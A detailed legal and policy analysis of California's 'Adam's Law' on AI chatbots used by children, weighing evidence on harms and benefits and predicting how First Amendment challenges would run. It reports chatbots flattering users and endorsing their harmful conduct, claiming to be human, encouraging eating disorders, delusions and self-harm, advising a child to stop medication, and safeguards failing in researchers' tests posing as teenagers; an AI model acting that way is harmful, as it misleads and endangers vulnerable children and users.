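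The attorneys general of 42 states described more such conversations in a letter to AI companies in December 2025. Parents reported that chatbots had claimed to be real people who felt abandoned, encouraged eating disorders, and suggested to a child that the guests at the child's birthday had come only to mock them. These reports closely match several output rules, but they are a collection of bad cases, so they don't show how often such conversations occur.

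Researchers have tested chatbots by posing as teenagers. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It then sent 60 prompts repeatedly and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm lab also tested chatbots and found their safeguards inadequate, according to a supporter's letter that the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee quotes.

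Such tests show that the safeguards could fail, but the researchers chose questions likely to make them fail, and companies have since replaced the models tested. Surveys give a better idea of ordinary use. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 17% of the children who had used chatbots reported seeing something that "wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age". Only a third of these children told a trusted adult. That description could cover a swear word as well as a sexual approach, so the 17% is a poor measure of serious harm.

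The evidence on dependence is weaker. In the same survey, 20% of children who used AI said that it would be hard to go without it for a month, as did 42% of daily users. That may not indicate harmful dependence, since many adults would say the same of their phones. Daily users were also more likely to be lonely, with 54% feeling lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media acknowledges that lonely children may be turning to AI for support, in which case loneliness would be causing the heavy use. The survey also counted search summaries and writing assistants as AI, so a child who relies on a grammar checker could be counted as dependent.

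### Evidence about adults

Controlled experiments are better at separating cause from correlation, but the main ones studied adults. In a four-week trial published in 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those assigned to discuss personal matters became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to become less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

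People who chatted longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. California would most like to use this finding to support its time limits. But the researchers let participants decide how long to chat, so the finding has the same weakness as the survey of children.

A study in *Science* (2026), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, supports the state's position on flattery. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the study found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did. After a single conversation with a flattering chatbot, participants were more certain that they were right and less willing to make up after a quarrel. This is evidence that flattery causes harm, but the participants were adults and the harm was fairly mild.

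In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million users at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The committee cites a related estimate of 560,000 users a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither figure separates children from adults or shows that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Both are good arguments for a crisis protocol, because many people in danger will use a chatbot even if it never harms anyone.

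### Evidence of benefit

Under either test, a court would also consider what children would lose. In the Pew survey, McClain and colleagues found that 26% of all teenagers considered chatbots extremely or very helpful for schoolwork and another 25% somewhat helpful. Only 3% found them of little or no help, and the rest didn't use them for schoolwork. Common Sense Media found that 56% of children who struggle to focus on assignments used AI for schoolwork every week, compared with 45% of other children. Children who already find school hard may therefore lose the most under a one-hour limit.

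Some young people also value emotional support from chatbots. In a 2025 survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, Ryan McBain and colleagues found that about 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93% of them thought the advice was helpful. People can misjudge whether advice is helpful, especially if the chatbot flatters them.

Better evidence comes from a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built. They studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Those who used Therabot for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. Therabot was a specialised product under close supervision, and no child took part, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT should treat a depressed 14-year-old. But it weakens any claim that relying on a chatbot for emotional support is always harmful.

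### The missing study behind the time limits

Neither the committee analyses nor the other evidence described here cites a study showing that harm begins, or rises sharply, after one hour in a session or two hours in a day. The nearest figure is from the sponsors' publicity, which Bay City News' *Bay Area Legislators Introduce Bill to Protect Children From AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) reports as saying that users spend an average of 93 minutes a day with AI chatbots. This figure measures how long people use chatbots and does not show how long is safe. If it is accurate, an average user would not reach the two-hour daily limit.

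The 42 attorneys general asked companies for sixteen safeguards, including safety tests, outside audits and age-appropriate replies, but did not ask for time limits. TechNet, an industry group, told the legislature that the limits might suit some products but not a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. It also thought the limits pre-empted the operator's own risk assessment, which is supposed to identify each product's dangers.

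California's best argument for the session limit is that long conversations can weaken a chatbot's safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged this in August 2025, and the statute's memory rule refers to the "risk of degradation" of safety measures. The argument is plausible, but it supports a limit on the number of messages in a conversation more than a limit on time. A child who types quickly can send hundreds of messages in an hour, while another might spend that hour on a single maths problem. The argument also doesn't explain the daily limit, because starting a new conversation could restore the safeguards.

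The state could still collect the missing evidence. Researchers could randomly assign some willing families to a one-hour limit and compare how the children fare, although nobody could ethically assign children to a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

### What the evidence supports elsewhere in the law

The output rules vary just as much. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended them as covering "abhorrent content" that would probably make a human adult liable for saying it to a child. That fairly describes encouraging suicide or having sexual conversations, but not excessive praise, since adults aren't liable for overpraising a child.

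The study of flattery also supports a narrower rule than the one California enacted, because it focused on chatbots that endorse a user's bad conduct. An earlier draft of the law was closer to this focus. It covered validation likely to undermine a user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Industry groups complained that this wording was subjective, and the legislature replaced it with "excessive praise or flattery", which is easier to read but matches the evidence less closely.

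The rules against expressing romantic interest and claiming to be human have better support, since the attorneys general reported chatbots doing both with children. The evidence for the rule against encouraging emotional reliance is poor. Common Sense Media found that a quarter of children who discuss their problems with AI sometimes feel it understands them better than most people do. This may mean that they are unhealthily attached to it or that few people listen to them.

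The evidence for the health rule is mixed. More than half of the children who use AI have asked it about their health or body, and 27% of daily users would ask a chatbot before an adult. The report of a chatbot telling a child to stop taking prescribed medication supports a rule against reckless treatment advice, but it doesn't justify one as broad as California's. The more children rely on chatbots for health information, the more such a broad rule harms them.

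The state's case for the memory rule is mostly theoretical. The committee quotes researchers who argue that a personalised chatbot can create an "echo chamber of one", in which the chatbot and a vulnerable user reinforce each other's false beliefs. That is a reason to stop a chatbot from returning to a child's delusions, but making it forget ordinary schoolwork, such as a history essay from the day before, does nothing to prevent them.

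Drafts of the bill included a narrower limit on push notifications, silencing them only from midnight to 6 a.m. and during school hours, which would protect sleep and lessons. The enacted law turns them off all day unless a parent intervenes, and none of the analyses explains why the narrower limit wouldn't work.

The tests in which safeguards failed support the risk assessment, because they suggest that operators weren't finding these problems themselves. The age checks don't need separate evidence, and there is none, but they are justified only to the extent that the protections they make possible are justified.

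### Less restrictive alternatives

Critics most often suggest voluntary parental controls, and many already exist. After the Raine family sued, OpenAI announced that parents could link their accounts to a teenager's, turn off memory and receive an alert if the teenager seemed to be in acute distress. Meta introduced daily time limits and summaries of teenagers' chats, and xAI added a children's mode to its chatbot Grok.

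California replies that these controls help only children whose parents use them. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* reports that only 51% of parents in the Pew survey thought their teenager used chatbots, although 64% of teenagers did. In Common Sense Media's survey, 44% of children said that no parent had talked to them about using AI safely. Parents who don't know that their child uses a chatbot won't set limits on it, but they also won't lift the state's limits if the child needs more time to study.

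FIRE has a good precedent in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000). The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a federal rule that in practice confined sexual cable channels to late-night hours. Households could already have the channels blocked for free, but fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had asked. The Court still struck down the rule, because the government hadn't shown that parents would ignore the option if properly told about it. California could likewise require operators to offer a time limit prominently and let each family decide. It would have to prove that this wouldn't work before imposing its own limit.

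Another option is for the state to require operators to publish safety test results without prescribing how their chatbots work, though this does little for a child who is already in danger. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, a critique of a federal bill with time limits and parental controls, prefers "outcome-based safety standards" to rules on design. Such standards leave companies more freedom but can make the vagueness problem worse. An operator knows what a one-hour limit requires but may have to guess what counts as psychological harm.

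California would find it harder to dismiss targeted safeguards. SB 243's crisis referrals and break reminders had been in force for only eight months when the legislature passed Adam's Law, and TechNet objected that there was "no empirical record" of whether they worked. Another bill, AB 1988, would have required a chatbot to encourage a user in crisis to seek human help, then to pause for 20 minutes if the user repeated or escalated the threat. That pause would have interrupted speech only after a specific sign of danger, while the default limits in Adam's Law stop every child after an hour.

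FIRE prefers to rely on existing law, arguing that liability belongs to "the person who commits unlawful acts rather than the instrument". States are now testing how far existing law reaches AI companies. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

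These suits support FIRE's case by showing that officials can act without a new chatbot law. Critics could reply that lawsuits come too late. Sewell Setzer's mother settled her case almost two years after he died. The threat of damages may prevent later deaths, but only if companies expect to lose. If the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies, as FIRE argues, OpenAI could use the same defence against the attorneys general, and existing law would be a weaker alternative to a new one than it seems.

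Liability may not leave children with more access to speech either. After several families sued, Character.AI banned users under 18. The ban raises no First Amendment problem because the company chose it, but a teenager who wants to write stories with a chatbot would be better off with a two-hour daily limit.

### The same evidence under two tests

Ambiguous evidence isn't enough under strict scrutiny, but intermediate scrutiny lets California act on a reasonable prediction if the harm is "real, not merely conjectural". The predictions below are inferences from the evidence and precedents, and assume that a court treats chatbot output as speech.

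| Provision | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging suicide or self-harm | Probably survives | Survives |
| Romantic interest in a child | Could go either way | Probably survives |
| Excessive praise or flattery | Probably fails | Uncertain |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | Probably fails | Uncertain |
| Time limits | Almost certainly fail | Probably survive |
| Memory off by default | Probably fails | Probably survives |
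| Push notifications off at all hours | Probably fails | Uncertain |

The four output rules in the table are content-based, so the right-hand column is mostly hypothetical for them. FIRE's fifth premise is therefore probably right about flattery and emotional reliance but wrong about suicide.

The level of scrutiny matters most for the time limits. Under strict scrutiny, the lack of any study would almost certainly defeat them, and FIRE could also argue that a child can switch to another company's chatbot. Under intermediate scrutiny, the correlations between heavy use and loneliness, and the tendency of safeguards to weaken, might justify a cautious limit that parents can lift. The Ninth Circuit accepted similar reasoning about habit-forming use when it upheld California's rule on private social media accounts.

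Even then, the state could lose for not seriously trying narrower measures, as Massachusetts did in *McCullen*, the abortion clinic case. A challenger could point to SB 243's break reminders, which California is repealing without finding out whether they work. The limits also interrupt a child's algebra lesson, even though the danger comes mainly from emotional conversations. California might answer that an operator can't reliably tell the two apart, since Adam Raine began by asking ChatGPT for homework help.

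## How a lawsuit would run

As of 6 December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over Adam's Law or any other state's companion chatbot law. Families and state officials have sued chatbot companies over the companies' own conduct. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes one of these cases, Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies, as the first state action against an AI chatbot. In a challenge to Adam's Law, an operator or a user would instead sue the state.

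Any account of how a challenge to Adam's Law would run is a prediction. The best guides are the suits that technology companies filed in 2026 against laws on social media feeds and AI-made images.

### What Google, Meta, TikTok and xAI filed

On 4 November 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok each sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, over AB 1709. *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law takes effect in January and bars social media companies from offering under-16s features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations. Google and Meta filed in the Northern District of California and TikTok in the Central District, according to the Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026). Each company seeks relief only for its own services, so these are as-applied challenges.

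The three complaints emphasise different injuries. Google stresses parents' freedom to choose, TikTok argues that it would have to redesign its service for younger users, and Meta says the law makes the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech". Google also argues that Section 230, a federal law on liability for online content, overrides the limits on both feeds and autoplay, but the Dispute Index describes its First Amendment claim as covering only the feeds.

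An operator could adapt Meta's, TikTok's and Google's arguments to challenge Adam's Law. Meta's would work best against the output rules, and TikTok's against the time and memory limits. Google's would be weak against the default limits, because parents can lift them, but stronger against the output rules, which parents can't switch off.

EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*, a critical account from a privacy group, says the suits mostly repeat arguments that Judge Davila rejected in August in the SB 976 cases. That seems fair, but his ruling was preliminary and the companies have appealed. TikTok also filed in a different district, so its argument is before a different court.

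xAI's suit against Minnesota concerns tools that make fake nude images, so it is a less direct model. Its complaint says the state's ban "imposes an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech", as Cortright (2026), in *xAI Argues Minnesota’s Ban on ‘Nudification’ Violates the First Amendment*, reports. An overbroad law restricts a lot of protected speech along with the speech a state may ban. xAI therefore drew attention to the least harmful images. Coleman (2026), in *Musk's X.AI Sues to Stop Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Ban*, summarises its complaint as being about steep fines for images that needn't be sexual or even suggestive.

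A chatbot operator would probably do the same, emphasizing uses like chemistry homework rather than flirtation. It would be wise to sue earlier than xAI, which filed only days before the ban was due to start on 1 August, according to MPR News' *Elon Musk’s company sues Minnesota over new law to bar manipulated images* (2026). xAI lost the first round partly because of that delay.

### What a violation could cost

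To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which requires an actual or threatened injury that the defendant causes and a court order could relieve. An operator doesn't have to break the law first. In *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), booksellers sued before anyone had enforced a ban on displaying sexual material where children could look at it. The Supreme Court allowed the suit because the booksellers would have to pay to comply or risk prosecution. It added that self-censorship is a harm even without a prosecution.

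The penalties make that threat more credible. They run up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one, double the amounts in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code. Under the enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, the Attorney General and certain local prosecutors can seek these penalties.

Suppose an operator carelessly releases an update that removes the notice telling children they are talking to an AI, and 10,000 children use the chatbot before anyone catches the mistake. At $5,000 per affected child, the maximum penalty is $50 million. If the operator removed the notice on purpose, the maximum is $150 million. A judge could order much less, but the statute doesn't define an "affected" child, so even children who didn't need the notice might count. If the same update also broke the one-hour limit, a prosecutor could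 treat that as a second violation and seek twice as much.

Local prosecutors have a financial reason to bring these cases because each office keeps the penalties it wins. The Attorney General's share goes into a special law enforcement fund.

Children who suffer actual harm can sue too, or a parent can sue for them. They can sue over the crisis protocol, the usage reminders and related safeguards, the default limits, the AI notice and the output rules, but not over the risk assessment, the advertising rules or the audits. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. A family that wins can recover its actual damages and legal fees. An earlier version of the bill also allowed punitive damages, but the legislature removed them.

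These sums could lead an operator to restrict more speech than the law requires. A teenager who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, and a single $5,000 penalty would cancel out more than 20 years of her subscription. The operator gains little by letting its chatbot give her a warm reply that might break the law, so it may make the chatbot colder or exclude her altogether. Either choice supports a claim that the law is already suppressing speech.

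### Who could sue

An operator would have to show that it wants to do something the law restricts. This is easy for the time limits, since a company might otherwise let a 16-year-old study with its chatbot all evening. It is awkward for some of the output rules. A company that already stops its chatbot from flirting with children loses little when the state requires this, and any other company would have to say in court that it wants to allow the flirting. Operators are more likely to argue that they can't distinguish ordinary warmth from banned flattery and will have to suppress both.

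Some operators can't challenge every provision. An operator that excludes children must still check ages, but the output rules don't apply to it. It could probably challenge the output rules only by showing that it would admit children if a court struck those rules down. An operator with less than $500 million in annual revenue is exempt from the audits until 2032, so it has no present injury from them.

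It is unclear which operator would sue. OpenAI supported the law, and Character.AI is in bankruptcy proceedings and has banned minors. Google and Meta offer chatbots and have sued California before, and xAI has shown that it will sue a state over AI rules. None of them appears to have announced a challenge to Adam's Law.

A trade group can sue on its members' behalf if the claim doesn't depend on facts about each member. NetChoice failed this test on SB 976's feed rules, because each company's algorithm works differently, but Nelson let it challenge the rule on likes. NetChoice could therefore probably challenge a one-hour limit that is the same for every operator. It would have a harder time bringing a claim that a chatbot's replies express its developer's views, because that depends on how each company trains its model.

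Teenagers have a more direct injury, because the time limits cut off their conversations. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court said that listeners can sue over restrictions on someone else's speech only if they have a concrete and specific connection to the speaker. Rosa, the hypothetical 15-year-old who reaches her daily limit mid-story, uses her chatbot constantly, but a court might doubt that any speaker is involved. She could avoid that dispute by suing over the limits on her own messages.

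Rosa's harder problem is that a minor usually needs an adult to bring a federal case for her. The state would argue that a parent willing to sue could instead link an account and lift the limits. Rosa's parents have never linked an account, which is why the limits affect her so much, and they are unlikely to hire a lawyer for her. Another adult could ask the court to let them represent her. This problem doesn't arise with the output rules, because parents can't change them, so a family could challenge those together.

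A 17-year-old who sues in early 2027 may turn 18 before an appeal is over and then have nothing to gain from an injunction, so her lawyers would want a younger plaintiff as well.

An adult such as the man in the library could challenge the age checks only if his chatbot asks for proof of age. Operators can avoid asking by treating every user as a child, so he may have to wait to see what the operator does.

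FIRE probably can't sue merely because it opposes the law. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an organisation doesn't gain standing by spending money to fight a policy. FIRE is more likely to represent the plaintiffs, as it did in *Volokh v. James*.

### When a claim is ready for a court

A claim is ripe when the dispute is definite enough for a court to decide. A plaintiff doesn't have to wait until a law takes effect, and the companies challenging AB 1709 sued about two months beforehand. But courts may refuse to consider a challenge to a duty while important details of that duty are missing.

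| Provision | When it starts | Why a suit now might be premature |
|---|---|---|
| Determining users' ages | 1 January 2027 | The state may not have finished the rules for browser users |
| Default limits and output rules | 1 July 2027 | Little reason, since the text already specifies them |
| Risk assessment | 1 July 2027 | Little reason, for the same purpose |
| First audits of existing chatbots | By 1 January 2029 | The deadline is more than two years away |

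The Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice's challenge to SB 976's age checks was unripe because the Attorney General hadn't yet written the regulations. Adam's Law relies on the same regulations for browser users, so a challenger would do better to wait for the final version before contesting the law's age checks. Eichen and Leong expected that version by the end of 2026.

The Ninth Circuit's March ruling on California's design code left room to challenge age checks that "prevent access to content or require data collection for compliance", according to Privacy World's *The Future of the CA Age Appropriate Design Code Act* (2026). An age check that requires an anonymous library user to scan their face might do both.

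### One law for homework helpers and romance apps

FIRE might like a court to strike down the whole law, but *Moody* makes that difficult. The Supreme Court sent the Florida and Texas cases back because the lower courts had focused on the main feeds of the largest platforms and hadn't considered how the laws might affect, for example, the way Gmail filters messages or Etsy displays customer reviews.

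Judge Milan Smith explained in the March design code ruling that a court hearing a facial challenge must first work out which activities, by which companies, the law regulates. It must then decide which of these applications violate the First Amendment and weigh them against the rest. The challenger has to supply the evidence, and wins only if the unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the legitimate ones.

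This is a serious obstacle to a facial challenge to Adam's Law, because the same rule can have very different effects on different products.

| Rule | General assistant helping a 17-year-old | Romance app talking to a 13-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour session | Interrupts an essay, with little evidence of danger | Interrupts a relationship the state has good reason to worry about |
| No simulated romance | Rarely matters | Bans the app's main product for that child |
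| No excessive flattery | May discourage ordinary praise | May stop the app from manipulating the child |
| Risk assessment | Covers a huge range of subjects | Covers a narrower and more obviously risky product |

Even if a judge agrees that California can't interrupt the essay, the time limit could survive a facial challenge if California may apply it to the romance app and enough similar products. The challenger would need evidence of how many chatbots of each kind the law covers and what children do with them. Pew's finding that far more teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork than for emotional support would help, but it doesn't show how many products there are of each kind or how long the conversations last.

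An as-applied suit avoids most of this work. Google, for example, could show how teenagers use its own chatbot and argue that the one-hour limit is unconstitutional for that product, without defending every romance app in California. But Google would have to reveal a good deal about how its chatbot works. The state could ask for its internal safety tests, and grieving families might later seek the same documents. An as-applied claim can also fail on the facts. All three companies' claims did in August, when Davila found that they hadn't shown that their feeds were expressive.

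A challenger that wants broader relief could instead make facial claims against individual provisions. It would then have to consider only the applications of, say, the flattery rule, not those of the whole statute. The design code case supports this approach. The law firm Cooley's summary, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), explains that NetChoice lost its challenge to the code's definition of covered businesses but kept its injunction against the vague data and design rules.

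NetChoice might have done better if it had also pressed its as-applied claims. NetChoice (2024) argued in its complaint that the code was unconstitutional both on its face and as applied to the group's members. But the trial judge, who rejected the as-applied claims, said NetChoice gave them a single sentence in its request for an injunction.

In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026), a lawyer for Common Sense Media who filed a brief supporting the design code, reads the two California rulings as largely a defeat for NetChoice. Her reading is fair, but opponents can also learn from them. Their safest suit over Adam's Law would probably combine one operator's as-applied claim against the time limits with facial claims against the flattery rule and the risk assessment.

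### Getting the law blocked before July

A final judgment can take years. NetChoice sued over the design code in 2022, and in March 2026 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court for the second time. A challenger to Adam's Law would therefore ask for a preliminary injunction. It would have to show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest.

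In free speech cases the first requirement usually matters most. The Supreme Court said in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is irreparable harm, and California hardly contested the other three requirements in the design code case. The state might contest them more strongly in a case over Adam's Law, because it could point to children who died after conversations with chatbots and argue that an injunction would endanger others. That argument is strong for the crisis and suicide rules but weak for the rule against flattery.

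Timing could matter as much as the merits, because a ruling might come after the default limits begin. Meta's complaint over SB 976 is dated 13 November 2025, and Davila ruled on 5 August 2026, almost nine months later. At that pace, a suit filed on 6 December 2026 would get a decision in late August 2027, about eight weeks after the limits begin. A ruling could also come sooner, since in 2024 Davila took about seven weeks to rule on NetChoice's first motion against SB 976.

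A challenger that lost its initial motion might still get enforcement blocked during an appeal. NetChoice lost most of that 2024 motion, but the Ninth Circuit then stopped California from enforcing any part of the law NetChoice was challenging until the court decided the appeal.

Even a successful challenger might win protection only for itself. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably can't issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. That case was about a federal policy, but its reasoning would probably also limit an injunction against a state law. If xAI won alone, Google might still have to comply. A trade group could obtain an order covering all its members, which is a good reason for NetChoice to sue despite the difficulties with standing.

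An injunction against Bonta also wouldn't stop families from suing operators. A company that relied on it and turned off the time limits might still have to raise the First Amendment as a defense in a private suit.

### Section 230, vagueness and federal preemption

Challengers rarely rely on free speech alone. NetChoice's design code complaint also cited the Fourth Amendment, the Due Process and Commerce Clauses, the California Constitution and two federal statutes. The most likely additional arguments in a suit over Adam's Law are Section 230, vagueness and federal preemption.

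Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of someone else's information, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship* reports that all three November complaints rely on it. This defense suits social media better than chatbots, because users write the posts in a feed but a chatbot writes its own replies. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 wouldn't protect material an AI system generates. An operator would also have to argue that the replies are its own speech under the First Amendment but someone else's information under Section 230. The defense is more plausible when a chatbot merely quotes a web page. Section 230 has also been hard to use in recent product design cases. In August 2026, the Ninth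 Circuit dismissed an appeal in which Meta relied on it, and the court refused to delay a trial over harmful features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026).

A vagueness claim looks much stronger, at least against a few phrases. It relies on due process, which applies to rules about conduct as well as speech, so an operator could bring it even if a court decided that a chatbot's replies aren't speech. The court would then apply a more lenient test, however. The Ninth Circuit rejected NetChoice's argument that "addictive feed" was too vague but accepted its argument that "materially detrimental" was. The challenger would do best to target "excessive praise" and leave the time limits out of this claim, because they are precise.

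Federal law can also preempt, or override, a state law that conflicts with it. The most obvious basis for a preemption claim is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which restricts how online services collect personal information from children under 13. An operator might argue that California's rules on children's data are inconsistent with it. The trial judge in the design code case found that NetChoice was unlikely to succeed with its COPPA claim, partly because the parties had said too little about it. Adam's Law is even better protected than the design code, because it provides that nothing in it requires an operator to violate federal law. COPPA's age limit also means it can't be used to challenge rules for teenagers. A future federal law on AI could provide a stronger basis for preemption.

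### What would survive a partial defeat

Adam's Law has a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the statute in force if a court strikes down one part. California courts also check whether the invalid words can be removed cleanly, whether the remainder works without them, and whether the legislature would have enacted the remainder alone. The output rules should meet these tests easily because they are separate items in a list, so a court could delete the rule on flattery and keep the one on suicide.

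The severability clause covers applications of the law as well as its provisions. A judge could therefore bar California from enforcing the time limits against a general assistant while leaving them in force for a romance app. This makes total victory less likely for FIRE, but it may make a judge more willing to block a bad rule, because the good ones wouldn't be endangered.

The age provision is harder to remove. Most of the law's other duties depend on an operator having determined users' ages under that provision. If a court struck down the whole provision, operators could argue that those duties no longer applied to anyone because nobody's age had been determined under it. A court could avoid this by blocking only the browser checks and leaving the age signal sent by phones in place.

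Striking down all the new rules could also leave children with less protection than they have now. The act that created Adam's Law separately repeals SB 243's rules for known minors, so if a court struck down the new rules and treated the repeal as severable, neither set would apply. To decide whether the repeal is severable, the court would have to ask whether the legislature would have repealed the old protections without replacing them, and the sensible answer is no.
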